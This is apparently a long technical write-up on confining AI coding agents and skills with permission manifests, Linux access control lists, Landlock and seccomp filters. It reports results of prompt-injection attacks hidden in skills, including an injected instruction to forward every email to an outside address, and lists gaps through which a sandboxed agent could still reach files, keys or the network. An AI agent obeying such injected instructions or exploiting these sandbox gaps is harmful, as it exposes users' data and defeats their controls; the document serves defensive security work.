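Each entry names a capability and an effect (allow, confirm or deny), with optional constraints such as "inside the workspace only". The vocabulary includes capabilities that AgentBound lacks, such as loading text into the model's context, starting sub-agents, installing hooks and changing permission settings. A kernel has no system call that corresponds to loading text into a model's context, so the harness has to enforce any rule about it. SkillGuard combines the workspace's default rules, the manifests of the loaded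 skills and the user's approvals. An approval for the whole session keeps the constraints of the original entry, so it doesn't give access to other folders.

In 1,260 skills from a public marketplace, Pan and colleagues found 1,408 mentions of resources for the agent to use, and all but one fitted a predefined type, so the vocabulary is broad enough. But high coverage is easy to reach with types as wide as "file" and "external API", and it doesn't show whether a permission is narrow enough to stop an attack.

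They tested that with 50 skills from an existing benchmark, each containing a malicious instruction either disguised as part of the job or stated bluntly. The agents ran on small models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives results without and with SkillGuard. Its last column counts legitimate tasks completed in the runs with disguised attacks.

| Agent | Disguised attacks that succeeded (of 50) | Blunt attacks that succeeded (of 50) | Legitimate tasks completed |
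|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 (of 42) |
| Codex CLI | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 (of 41) |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 (of 41) |

Overall, the success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for disguised attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for blunt ones. Codex CLI gained the most protection but lost eight of its 40 completed tasks. The paper calls this a slight decrease, though most users would disagree. Pan and colleagues suggest that SkillGuard blocked legitimate steps missing from the manifest. The checks also increased token use by 24.7% on average, and Codex runs took nearly twice as long.

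In their experiment, Pan and colleagues automatically approved every request for a declared permission. They regard the results as a lower bound on the protection because a real user might refuse some requests. But people tend to click through approval prompts, so the actual protection may be close to that lower bound.

Some attacks still succeeded because they used permissions the skill needed anyway. One injected instruction told the agent to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address, and an email skill must be able to send email. Pan and colleagues conclude that network permissions should name domains. That would stop a skill from posting files to an unlisted website, but it would not stop the forwarding attack, because the forwarded mail goes through the same email service as legitimate mail. Another attack had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document it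 was supposed to edit, and no list of permitted resources would prevent that.

SkillGuard is also weaker below the tool call. Before a shell command runs, a language model predicts which capabilities the command and its scripts will need, and SkillGuard compares the prediction with the manifest. If the prediction is wrong, nothing checks the system calls that follow.

### A declaration in five lines

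Suppose an agent turns survey data into tables. It reads /data, writes /out, has no network access and starts no other programs. In plain notation, its declaration is:

```
read:       /data
write:      /out
network:    none
programs:   none
otherwise:  refuse
```

The declaration applies to the worker process that the harness starts to handle the files. The harness stays outside these limits, as it does with Codex's shell sandbox, because the model usually runs on a remote machine and the harness needs a connection to reach it.

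Documented mechanisms can enforce all five lines of the example. Several come from products already described, and another comes from Assay, a small open-source sandbox. Assay's *Sandbox Policies Reference* lists separate read, write and execute flags for each path, which Landlock enforces. Many real declarations also need the last four rows of the table, which are not part of the example.

| Line | Documented mechanism | Does a fixed kernel rule express it well? |
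|---|---|---|
| read: /data | Landlock rule (OpenShell, Assay); read-only mount (AgentBound); access control list for the agent's own user ID | Yes |
| write: /out | The same three, with write access | Yes, once somebody has decided about reading back and deleting |
| network: none | Firewall with no permitted addresses (AgentBound); seccomp filter that refuses network sockets | Yes |
| programs: none | seccomp filter on the calls that load a program; Landlock without the execute right (Assay) | Mostly |
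| otherwise: refuse | Landlock for unlisted paths (OpenShell); seccomp filter for unlisted system calls | Yes, but separately for each kind of access |
| *network: only api.example.com* | Proxy that checks host names (OpenShell); addresses looked up at launch (AgentBound) | **No** |
| *web: read issues, change nothing* | Proxy that reads the web request (OpenShell) | **No** |
| *environment: only one variable* | The launcher passes in nothing else (AgentBound) | **No**, the launcher does this before the program starts |
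| *ask the user first* | Hook in the harness (SkillGuard) | **No** |

The first line is too narrow, because a program has to read its own code and libraries before it can read any data. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a way of finding MCP servers that can leak credentials, in which each server gets read-only access to its program file, its dependencies and the system folders it requires. OpenShell's sample policy lists /usr, /lib and /etc, among others. Whoever translates the declaration has to add such folders, and should check their contents first, because /etc can contain passwords for local services.

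The rule "Programs: none" must take effect after the worker's own program has loaded, or it will block the worker too. A process can copy itself without loading a new program, so a declaration meant to forbid extra processes must include a separate rule for that. "Programs: none" stops the worker from running other programs on the disk but doesn't limit what the worker itself computes. For example, a worker written in Python can still execute new Python code inside its own process.

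A web domain is the hardest common case to enforce because a kernel rule can match only an IP address and port. One domain can have many IP addresses that change over time, and unrelated sites often share one. The user approves an exact web address in the dialog, but AgentBox looks up the IP addresses only once, at launch, and the firewall stores those instead of the name. If the site later moves, the server loses its connection. Until then, the server can also reach any other site at the same IP address.

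OpenShell instead uses a proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic. The proxy checks the host name, the port and which program is connecting. When it can read the web request, it can also distinguish fetching a page from changing one. The kernel then only has to block every route that bypasses the proxy, which it does well.

### Who writes it, and how they get it wrong

A skill's developer knows its code but gains little from describing it accurately. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and could read the metadata of 6,061. Only 770 of these listed any tools. Of those, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something the scanner found no sign of, and 157 skills did both. The researchers' company built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated it. The scanner also infers what a skill *could* do, which may be more than the skill needs.

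Studies of phone apps and browser extensions had found the opposite, that developers tend to request too many permissions. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, whereas nothing happens to a skill that requests too few. If registries start enforcing manifests, skill developers will probably start requesting too many as well.

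AgentBound leaves naming the folder to the user, who knows the task. But a task doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions that works. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. Roughly 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and other services, had several minimal sets of permissions, each allowing different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which is sensible but makes the prompt longer.

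An administrator doesn't know the task, so is better placed to set a maximum. UAAPS has a rule for packages that depend on other packages, and an organisation could apply the same rule to its users. The package that the user installs directly sets the maximum, and each dependency gets only the overlap between that maximum and its own list, plus any explicit exceptions. If the main package may read "src" and a dependency asks to read everything, the dependency gets "src". Oddly, a dependency that declares nothing inherits the whole maximum, so it ends up with more access than one whose author wrote a careful list.

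Models can draft declarations for any of these people, but they make mistakes. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks for which a model must specify read, write and execute rights for individual files before any work starts. According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), coding agents in that benchmark often left out necessary permissions and granted unnecessary ones.

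*From Procedures to Permissions* attributes part of the problem to training data, because a record of a successful run lists the files an agent opened but not which of them it needed. The researchers had a model turn skills into practice tasks with procedures that name the files and tools needed at each step. They then trained smaller models on the 2,871 runs that passed a check. On a separate test in which a main agent hands permissions to sub-agents, the precision of workspace permissions (the share of granted access that the subtask required) rose from 35.4% to 59.5% for the larger model, and task completion rose from 45.0% to 56.6%. Two in five grants were still unnecessary, so a person or a test has to check the draft. *My Credentials, Please* shows a simple way to test a generated policy by running the tool on a harmless job and confirming that the permissions suffice.

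Granting too little also causes problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. Results like Codex's eight lost tasks under SkillGuard lead people to switch a sandbox off.

A declaration can also grant access for longer than the task needs it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding task that needs one file at the start and a second file only for a later step. A fixed list has to include both, so the agent can access both for the whole run. The paper's remedy is a monitor that grants access to the second file when the step begins and withdraws it when the step ends. Fixed kernel rules can approximate this if the harness starts a new worker for each step with its own short declaration, but then someone has to write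 more declarations.

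## Restricting files with access control lists and Landlock

The worker that turns survey data into tables should read /data, write to /out and open nothing else. An access control list stores permissions with a file, and the kernel checks them against the user ID of any process that tries to open it. Landlock attaches the limits to the worker process instead, so they apply to every file the worker tries to open. Both add to the older permission bits.

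### Mode bits and a separate account

The nine permission bits, also called mode bits, consist of read (r), write (w) and execute (x) bits for the file's owner, its group and everyone else. If a file is marked rw-r-----, its owner can read and write it, its group can only read it, and everyone else has no access. On a directory, r allows listing the names inside, w allows adding and removing names, and x allows reaching the contents.

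An agent that runs as the developer can change these permission bits, so it is usually given its own account, as web servers and databases have been for decades. An administrator creates a user, for example "agent", and the harness starts the worker under that user's ID. The harness needs a privileged program such as sudo to do this, because an ordinary process can't switch to another user's ID. The agent then can't read the developer's login keys, because their permission bits normally let only the owner read them.

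But the new account can still read everything open to all users, which on a typical Linux disk includes most programs, many system settings and sometimes other people's project folders. It may also be unable to read /data, which belongs to the developer. The developer could open /data to all users, or to a group that includes the agent. But a file has only one group, and if colleagues already use that group to edit the data, adding the agent to it lets the agent edit too. Grünbacher notes in *POSIX Access Control Lists on Linux* that only the administrator can create groups or change their members, and that such workarounds make a system harder to understand and maintain.

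### How the kernel reads an access control list

An access control list (ACL) removes the limit of one owner and one group. Linux's version comes from a standard that nobody finished. The sponsors of the POSIX security extensions, which were to standardise such lists across Unix systems, withdrew in January 1998, and Linux adopted the last draft in November 2002. The list has six types of entry:

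| Entry | Example | Whose access it sets | Does the mask limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | user::rw- | The file's owner | No |
| Named user | user:agent:r-- | One other user | Yes |
| Owning group | group::r-- | The file's group | Yes |
| Named group | group:analysts:rw- | One other group | Yes |
| Mask | mask::rw- | Nobody's directly, but it caps the entries marked "Yes" | |
| Others | other::--- | Everybody else | No |

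When a process asks to open a file, the kernel looks for a match in a fixed order, which Grünbacher (2002), in *acl(5)*, sets out:

1. If the process's effective user ID is the owner's, the owner entry decides.
2. Otherwise, if that ID has a named entry, the entry and the mask must both contain the requested rights.
3. Otherwise, if any of the process's groups has an entry, one such entry must contain all the requested rights, and so must the mask.
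4. Otherwise, the entry for others decides.

The kernel stops at the first step that matches, even when the result is a refusal. An entry of "user:agent:---" therefore denies the agent access to a file that everybody else can read. Denying access to a group this way is less reliable, and *acl(5)* calls it bad practice, because a process may find a way to drop its membership of the group and so escape the entry. The kernel also doesn't combine permissions from different groups. If one of the agent's groups may read a file and another may write it, the agent can open the file for reading or for writing, but not for both at once.

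The kernel also checks every directory on the way to the file. To reach /data/survey.csv, the agent needs the x right on /data as well as an entry on the file itself. An administrator can therefore block other accounts from everything in a home directory by removing their x right on it, whatever the individual files allow.

### A mask that removes a right

The mask keeps ACLs compatible with programs written before ACLs existed. Such a program might set a file's group bits to r-- and rely on that to prevent anyone except the owner from writing to it. If named entries could grant more than the group bits, other users might still be able to write to the file. In a file with named entries, the group bits therefore represent the mask, and a right takes effect only if both the entry and the mask contain it.

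Suppose the developer, whose account is "dev", has given the agent read and write access to the survey file, and some program has since set the group bits to r--. The list now looks like this:

```
# file: /data/survey.csv
# owner: dev
user::rw-
user:agent:rw-      #effective:r--
group::r--
mask::r--
other::r--
```

The worker runs as "agent" and calls openat to open the file for writing. Its user ID isn't the owner's, so the kernel checks the named-user entries and finds one for "agent". That entry contains w but the mask doesn't, so the effective right is r-- and the call fails with EACCES ("Permission denied"). The kernel doesn't check the entries for groups or others. If the worker then opens the file for reading only, the call succeeds because both the entry and the mask contain r.

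The mask is a fragile way to limit an agent to reading. The command "chmod g+w" normally lets a file's group write to it, but here it changes the mask to rw-, and the write permission in the agent's entry takes effect again. (Grünbacher considers this a feature, because the mask can suspend rights temporarily without deleting them.) The ordinary file listing also shows the mask where people expect the group's rights, and only a plus sign at the end indicates that a longer list exists. A developer who wants the agent to read but not write should put r-- in the agent's own entry.

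### New files, deleted files and open files

A directory can have a second list, called the default ACL, which new files inherit as their own list. New subdirectories inherit it both as their own list and as their default ACL. The system does not use the default ACL when checking access to the directory itself.

Because the worker runs under a separate account, the tables it creates in /out belong to "agent", and the developer may be unable to edit them. Giving /out the default entry "user:dev:rwx" solves this by adding an entry for the developer to every new table. The program that creates the file can still reduce or remove the developer's access, because the kernel limits the inherited entries to the permissions that the program specifies. If it specifies rw-rw-rw-, the developer gets rw-. If it specifies rw-------, as programs handling private data often do, the mask is empty and the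 developer's entry has no effect.

Default entries also don't apply to files moved in from elsewhere. According to *acl(5)*, mv always tries to preserve a file's access control list, while cp preserves it only on request. The agent may therefore be unable to read a new survey that the developer moves into /data, although it can read one that the developer copies there.

Deleting a file removes its name from a directory, so it depends on the directory's permissions. With w and x on /out, the agent can delete any table there and create another with the same name, even if its entry on the old table was only r--. In a directory with the sticky bit set, such as /tmp, only the file's owner, the directory's owner or an administrator can delete a file. ACLs cannot let the agent add files to /out without also letting it remove its own files.

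As with mode bits, changing an access control list doesn't close files that a process already has open. To be sure of cutting off access, the developer has to end the process.

### What a list on a file cannot do

A file's owner can change its ACL as well as its mode bits. If the agent runs under a separate account, this matters mainly in /out, where the agent owns what it creates. It can give every account on the machine access to its tables, or remove the developer's entry from their ACLs.

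If a skill's script, a local MCP server and the worker all run as "agent", they still have the same file rights, even if only one of them needs the survey data. An administrator can create an account for each, but the lists grow with the number of accounts. Grünbacher thinks a list with more than a handful of entries is usually a sign of bad design and recommends groups instead. Checking the lists adds little delay. On a 1.1 GHz computer in 2003, most file systems took one or two microseconds per check once the lists were in memory.

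Administrators' privileges override file permissions altogether. An agent that can run sudo without a password is not restricted by any entry in any list.

The worst gap is that access control lists have no equivalent of the example declaration's line "otherwise: refuse", because each list protects only one file or directory. Someone would have to find every other file that the agent's account can read and remove that access without breaking the programs that need those files.

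### Landlock: limits that belong to the process

Landlock, added in Linux 5.13, applies restrictions to a process. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's documentation, describes it as a way for any process, including an unprivileged one, to restrict itself securely. The developer therefore needs neither an administrator nor a second account. A worker running under the developer's user ID can give up access to the login keys even though that ID owns them.

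A process does this with three system calls. It creates a ruleset, adds rules to it and applies it. For the survey worker, the steps in plain notation are:

```
create ruleset   handle: every file right, TCP and UDP ports
add rule         /usr, /lib   read files, list directories
add rule         /data        read files, list directories
add rule         /out         write, truncate, create regular files
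restrict self
```

A process creates a Landlock ruleset by listing the rights that the ruleset will "handle". The kernel refuses handled rights except where a rule grants them, and the ruleset doesn't restrict the others. So the "otherwise: refuse" line applies only to listed rights. If the list includes writing but omits truncating, the worker can't write to a protected file but may be able to empty it. Salaün's reason for this design is that a kernel update should never make an existing sandbox stricter and break the program inside it.

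**Adding rules.** The process opens a directory and passes its descriptor to the kernel with the rights the process will keep there. The rule covers the directory and everything beneath it, though a rule can also cover a single file. Network rules specify a port but not an address, so a rule for port 443 allows encrypted web traffic to any website. The survey worker has no network rules, and the kernel refuses it every TCP and UDP port.

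To apply Landlock restrictions to itself, a process first sets the no_new_privs attribute, which prevents it and its descendants from gaining privileges by loading a specially marked program. It then calls landlock_restrict_self. Landlock requires the attribute from unprivileged processes because a privileged program that inherited unexpected limits might misbehave in a way the caller could exploit. Usefully, the attribute also prevents an agent from gaining privileges through sudo.

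In this example, the worker applies the rules to itself after its program has loaded, so no rule needs to grant execution. A launcher that applies them before loading the worker has to grant execution of the worker's own program files. The rules produce these results:

| What the worker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read /data/survey.csv | Allowed |
| Write to /data/survey.csv | Refused |
| Create /out/table.csv | Allowed |
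| Read /out/table.csv back | Refused |
| Delete or rename /out/table.csv | Refused |
| Read a login key in the developer's home folder | Refused, even under the developer's ID |

Landlock controls file creation and deletion separately, which ACLs can't do. Refusing deletion also prevents renaming, because renaming a file requires the right to remove its old name. Many programs save by writing a temporary file and renaming it, so they would fail to save in /out under these rules.

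When Landlock refuses access, the system call fails with an error, usually EACCES, and the process keeps running, as it does after an ACL refusal. Neither mechanism counts refused attempts. Ending the process after a violation requires a separate control.

### Inheritance, layers and the missing "deny"

Every process that the worker starts inherits its restrictions, and no system call removes them. A process can only add another ruleset, which becomes a further layer. If L₁ to Lₙ are the layers, the kernel's decision is:

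access = ordinary permissions AND L₁ AND L₂ AND … AND Lₙ

Landlock applies rulesets in layers, and a process can access a file only if every layer, the mode bits and any ACL allow it. Landlock can therefore never grant what the mode bits or an ACL refuse. Within a layer, one rule that allows the access is enough, whether it covers the file itself or a directory above it. A harness can apply a broad ruleset to all its commands, and a tool started by one of them can add further restrictions without knowing which rules already apply. Landlock allows at most 16 layers, so a chain of programs that each add their own can reach this limit.

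Within a Landlock layer, any matching rule can grant access, and no other rule can take it away. An agent that may write to the project folder may therefore write to everything in it, including configuration files that NVIDIA wants to protect from changes. The developer can list the permitted subfolders individually, which is awkward when the agent creates new ones, or protect the files another way, such as with a read-only mount. The launcher must set up the mount before applying Landlock's file restrictions, because a process under those restrictions can't change mounts.

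Permanent restrictions also cause a problem when a task needs a second file only at a later step, because the worker can't regain access that it has given up. But Landlock, like file permissions, checks read and write access when a process opens a file, and processes can pass open descriptors to each other. A trusted supervisor outside the sandbox could therefore open the second file when that step begins and pass the worker a descriptor. For the same reason, a file that the harness opened before applying the rules stays usable afterwards, so the harness should close any files the worker doesn't need.

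A worker running under the developer's user ID shares that ID with the developer's other programs. Landlock partly isolates the worker from them by stopping a sandboxed process from using the kernel's debugging interface to inspect or control processes outside its sandbox. Salaün notes that this also protects sensitive entries in /proc, the directory where Linux exposes information about running processes.

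The biggest remaining gap in file protection is that Landlock doesn't restrict some operations, including chmod, chown, stat and setxattr. A worker that can't open a login key can still learn the key file's size. If it runs as the developer, it can also change the file's permission bits and its ACL, which Linux stores as an extended attribute that setxattr can modify. A sandboxed worker could therefore give every other account on the machine access to one of the developer's private files, even though it can't read the file itself. Running the worker under a separate account prevents it from doing this to the developer's files, because it no longer owns them. Where an administrator can set up a separate account, it makes sense to use it together with Landlock.

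### What later versions added

Landlock has gained features steadily, and each set of features has an ABI version number that a program can get from the kernel. The Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)* lists the kernel release for each version from 1 to 8. Salaün's requests to merge the later changes, *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) and its successors for v7.2-rc1 and v7.3-rc1, give the releases for the next three versions.

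| ABI version | Linux release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Control over reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | A right to move or link files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | Control over truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Control over TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control over commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Blocking of signals, and of connections to abstract UNIX sockets, outside the sandbox |
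| 7 | 6.15 | Options for logging refusals |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying rules to all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Control over connections to UNIX sockets that have a path |
| 10 | 7.2 | Control over UDP ports; muting of chosen log entries |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting no_new_privs and the ruleset in one step |
| 12 | Probably 7.4 | Control over administrator-type privileges and namespaces |

Version 12, which appears in the October 2026 documentation, restricts capabilities (the separate privileges that make up an administrator's power) and namespaces (the private views of the system from which containers are built). An unprivileged process can create a user namespace and receive every capability inside it, which exposes parts of the kernel it could not otherwise reach. Few machines will have version 12 yet, because Linux 7.4 was still in testing in November, when *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds,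 2026) announced its second release candidate.

Version 9 may matter more for agents than its row suggests. Many background services listen on UNIX sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Some of these services keep login keys unlocked for use. On kernels without version 9, an agent that Landlock prevents from reading a key file may still be able to connect to such a service and have it use the key.

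Landlock's TCP rights cover only TCP. Early kernels also applied them to related protocols such as SCTP by mistake, which has since been fixed. Enforcing a declaration of "network: none" therefore requires a further rule on which kinds of socket the worker may create, which seccomp filters can supply.

By default, Landlock doesn't log the refusals that an agent's developer would most like to see. The kernel logs refusals when a program restricts itself and then breaks its own rules, since that suggests a bug or an attack. It stops logging them once the process loads another program, on the assumption that whoever wrote the rules can't be expected to know how other programs behave. If a harness restricts a child process and then starts a shell in it, the shell's refused attempts therefore never reach the audit log. Version 7 of Landlock's interface has a flag that turns this logging on. Linux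 7.3 also added tracepoints, which can be used to observe refusals whatever the logging flags are.

Landlock versions differ between machines, and some machines have no Landlock because their distribution left it out or didn't enable it at startup. Salaün strongly recommends a best-effort approach, much like OpenShell's default, in which a program checks the version, drops the rights that the kernel doesn't support and applies the rest. On Linux 6.1, a launcher that did this would start the survey worker with full network access, even though the worker's declaration allows none. A launcher for agents should therefore abort if Landlock or even one of the rights it has to restrict is unsupported, unless another mechanism enforces the missing restrictions.

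Landlock comes somewhat closer than Linux as a whole to being small enough to verify, as Anderson required. In August 2026, Salaün reported that tests covered 91.6% of Landlock's 2,571 lines of code. But a flaw elsewhere in the kernel can still defeat it, and Landlock itself has had flaws. One, since fixed, let a process widen its access by moving or linking files under an unusual arrangement of mounts.

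Many containers build their file system with OverlayFS, which merges several directories into one. A Landlock rule on one of the underlying directories doesn't restrict the merged directory, so the rules have to name the paths the worker will use.

### Windows and macOS

Windows uses ACLs on NTFS, its standard file system. *Implementing an advanced access control model on Linux*, by Kumar K.V, Grünbacher and Banks, describes the Windows model as more powerful and more complex than the POSIX one. Windows ACLs can deny access as well as allow it, and they have separate rights for deleting a file and changing its ACL.

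Windows can also give two processes run by the same user different file rights. Every process has an access token that records its user and groups, and a program can start another with a restricted token. Windows then runs a second check against a shorter list of identities and grants access only if both checks pass. OpenAI's Codex sandbox for Windows starts commands with a restricted token and adds entries to the ACLs of the folders they may write to. A stronger mode, which needs an administrator's approval to set up, runs the commands under separate local accounts.

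On macOS, Seatbelt fills Landlock's role. A launcher applies a profile, which is a set of rules about paths, network connections and other operations. A profile can allow writing to a project folder except for one subfolder, which Landlock can't do. But Apple has long marked sandbox-exec, the command that applies a profile, as deprecated, and it doesn't document the profile language for outside developers. Codex and Claude Code still depend on Seatbelt, so a change by Apple could break their sandboxes on macOS.

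## Restricting system calls with seccomp filters

Landlock and access control lists limit which files the survey worker can open, but they don't stop it from doing things like changing a file's permission bits or creating a kind of network socket that Landlock doesn't handle. A seccomp filter can block these operations. The filter is a small program that the kernel runs each time a process makes a system call, and its result determines whether the call goes ahead. A filter can enforce the declaration's lines "network: none" and "programs: none", but not "read: /data" or "write: /out".

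Andrea Arcangeli wrote seccomp, short for "secure computing", for grid computing, in which people let strangers run calculations on their spare machines. It first appeared in Linux 2.6.12 in 2005. Kerrisk (2015) explains in *limiting kernel attack surface with seccomp* that a process switched it on by writing "1" to a file under /proc and could never switch it off. This original "strict mode" still exists and permits four system calls: read, write, _exit and sigreturn, which a process uses to resume after handling a signal. Any other call ends the thread that made it. (Threads are parts of a process that run at the same time and share its memory.) Strict mode suits a program that only calculates, but under it the survey worker couldn't open its data file. In 2012, Linux 3.5 let processes on ordinary PCs supply their own filters. Programmers write these for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF),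 a simple virtual machine that network tools had used since the early 1990s to select packets. Web browsers and container software now rely on such filters.

### What a filter receives

To make a system call on x86-64, the architecture of most PCs and servers, a process puts the call's number in the register rax and up to six arguments in other registers, then executes an instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode. As *Seccomp-BPF* (2026) explains, the filter runs after this switch but before the kernel starts the function that handles the call. If the filter refuses the call, that function never runs.

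The kernel gives the filter a read-only record, which the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* defines:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| nr | The number of the system call |
| arch | The processor architecture whose calling rules the process used |
| instruction_pointer | The address of the instruction that made the call |
| args | Six argument values of 64 bits each |

The record that a filter reads for each system call contains no user ID, program name or file path. A filter also keeps no state between calls, so it can't limit a process to opening ten files. A filter can have at most 4,096 instructions and can only jump forwards, which guarantees that it finishes.

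A filter should check the architecture before the call number, because the same number can refer to different calls on different architectures. A 64-bit PC can usually also run 32-bit programs, which use a different set of call numbers, and a process can switch between the two sets. Number 1 is "write" in the 64-bit set and "exit" in the 32-bit set. Confusing those two is harmless, but other mix-ups could let through a call that the filter was meant to refuse. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* calls skipping this check the biggest pitfall.

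x86-64 also has a rarely used variant called x32, which has the same architecture value as ordinary 64-bit programs but sets an extra bit in its system call numbers. An allowlist of call numbers refuses x32 calls automatically because none of its entries have that bit set, but a filter using a denylist has to test for the bit as well.

### Installing filters and combining them

An unprivileged process must set no_new_privs, the attribute that Landlock also requires, before it installs a filter. The Linux man-pages explain that without this requirement, a user could install a filter that makes setuid, the call with which a program gives up administrator rights, report success without doing anything. The user could then start a privileged program, which would keep its administrator rights after trying to drop them. This might happen even if the filter made setuid return an error, because some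 programs don't check for one. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) found several common background services on FreeBSD, a relative of Linux, that never checked whether setuid had worked.

A child process inherits its parent's filters, and they stay in place when a process loads another program with execve. A filter on the worker therefore covers everything the worker starts. Within a process, a filter applies only to the thread that installs it, unless that thread sets a flag to extend the filter to the other threads.

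A process cannot remove a filter once it is installed. *SYSPART* (2023), which describes a way to generate filters automatically, explains that attackers who took over a process could otherwise allow the blocked calls again. A process can add filters as long as the existing ones still allow seccomp or prctl, the two calls that install them, so a program can give up calls as it stops needing them. The survey worker could open all its files and then add a filter that refuses openat, which would bring it close to the original strict mode.

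In *SysComb*, Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) measured how much programs gain from tightening their filters in this way. They divided the work of nine common servers, including web servers and databases, into phases and recorded the calls each phase needed. With filters that could only tighten, as in seccomp, the servers had on average 21% fewer calls available while answering requests than at startup, and 76% fewer while shutting down. A filter specific to the answering phase also gave better protection against 17 of 45 recent kernel vulnerabilities. The gain while answering requests is modest because these servers do most of their varied work in that phase. A worker that reads its input once and then calculates could probably give up more calls.

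When a thread has several filters, the kernel runs all of them on every call, starting with the newest, and applies the strictest verdict. From strictest to most lenient, the possible verdicts are to end the process, end the thread, send the thread a signal, return an error, ask a supervisor, notify a debugger, log the call and allow it, or simply allow it. If F₁ to Fₙ are the filters, then:

verdict = strictest of F₁(call), F₂(call), …, Fₙ(call)

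If the harness installs a filter that allows socket for all its commands, and the worker adds one that returns an error for it, the worker's attempts to create a socket fail. If the harness's filter ends any process that tries to mount a disk, the worker can't override this by adding a filter that allows mounting. A kernel that doesn't recognise the action a filter returns ends the process (or, before Linux 4.14, the thread), so an older kernel never treats a newer action as permission.

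### Three calls by the survey worker

A shortened allowlist for the survey worker looks like this in plain notation:

```
if the architecture is not x86-64:    end the process
if the number is one of these:        allow
      0  read          9  mmap
      1  write        11  munmap
      3  close        12  brk
      5  fstat       231  exit_group
      8  lseek       257  openat
otherwise:                            return the error EPERM
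```

Besides the file calls, the list contains mmap, munmap and brk, which manage memory, and exit_group, which ends the process. Most real programs need more calls than these. The worker installs the filter after its program has loaded and it has applied its Landlock rules, because the list includes neither execve nor the calls that set up Landlock. The list also omits seccomp and prctl, so the worker can't add more filters later.

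The worker now prints a progress message, opens the survey file for reading and tries to create a network connection. The filter processes the three calls as follows:

| Call | Number | Arguments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| write | 1 | 1 (the output channel), an address in memory, 19 (bytes) | Allow |
| openat | 257 | −100 (the current folder), an address in memory, 0 (read only), 0 | Allow |
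| socket | 41 | 2 (internet, version 4), 1 (a stream), 0 | Error |

**write.** The architecture matches and call number 1 is on the list, so the filter allows the call and the kernel writes the 19 bytes. The filter doesn't check what the output channel is connected to. If the worker had inherited an open network connection from the harness, write could send data through it. "Network: none" therefore holds only if the harness closes such connections first.

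The filter also allows **openat**, but the worker doesn't have the file open yet, so the kernel still checks the permission bits, any access control list and the Landlock rules. Any of these checks can block the call.

**socket** is number 41, which isn't on the list, so the call returns EPERM ("Operation not permitted") and the kernel creates no socket. The call's first argument gives the type of network, so a filter can also allow sockets between programs on the same machine and refuse internet ones, though the survey worker needs neither.

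The filter enforces "Programs: none" in the same way, since the list omits execve (number 59). If a launcher installs the filter before it loads the worker, the filter has to allow execve. The worker can then use execve too, because the filter keeps no record of earlier calls and so can't limit execve to the launcher's one use. In that case, Landlock has to restrict which files the worker may execute.

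### Why the filter can't distinguish /data from /out

Suppose the worker tries to write to /data/survey.csv, which its declaration forbids, and then to /out/table.csv, which it allows. The filter receives these values:

| File | Number | First argument | Second argument | Third argument | Fourth argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /data/survey.csv | 257 | −100 | 0x7f51a2c03010 | 0x241 | 0x1b6 |
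| /out/table.csv | 257 | −100 | 0x7f51a2c03090 | 0x241 | 0x1b6 |

The third argument, which means "open for writing, create the file if necessary and empty it first", and the fourth, which sets a new file's permissions, are the same for both files. The second argument is only the address in the worker's memory where the path's text begins. It can change each time the program runs, and if the worker builds both paths in the same piece of memory, the two rows are identical. The filter can therefore refuse all writing by testing the third argument, but it can't refuse writing to just one of the two files.

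The kernel's developers deliberately prevent filters from reading the path stored at a memory address. If a filter checked the path there, another thread could change it before the kernel read it again to open the file. The network address for the connect call is also in memory, so a filter can't allow one server and refuse another. Some newer calls, such as openat2, even take their flags from a structure in memory. A filter can't tell whether openat2 will open a file for reading or writing, so the allowlist is right to leave it out.

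Landlock doesn't have this problem with paths, because it checks the file that the kernel has found. *System Programming for Linux Containers* (Kerrisk, 2023) lists Landlock as an answer to this limitation of seccomp, though with a question mark. Landlock does seem to be an answer for ordinary file access, but it doesn't inspect other arguments in memory, such as the host address in a connect call.

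Filters also block operations that Landlock doesn't restrict. The worker's allowlist, for example, leaves out the calls that change permission bits or extended attributes. The list also reduces how much kernel code the worker can reach, which was the main purpose of filters. This matters because file permissions and Landlock depend on the kernel working correctly, and an attacker can exploit a kernel bug only through a call that the process can make. The Linux kernel documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other controls.

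### Allowlists and denylists

The worker's filter is an allowlist, which refuses every call it doesn't list. A denylist lists the calls to refuse and allows the rest. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend allowlists, for much the same reasons that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to deny access by default.

A denylist gets weaker as the kernel gains system calls. Linux 5.6 added openat2 in 2020, and a denylist from 2019 that refuses open and openat would let it through. A process can also often make the same request in a different form. For some arguments, the kernel ignores the upper half of a 64-bit register but still passes the full value to the filter. A denylist that compares the whole register with a forbidden value may miss a request that the kernel treats as identical to the forbidden one.

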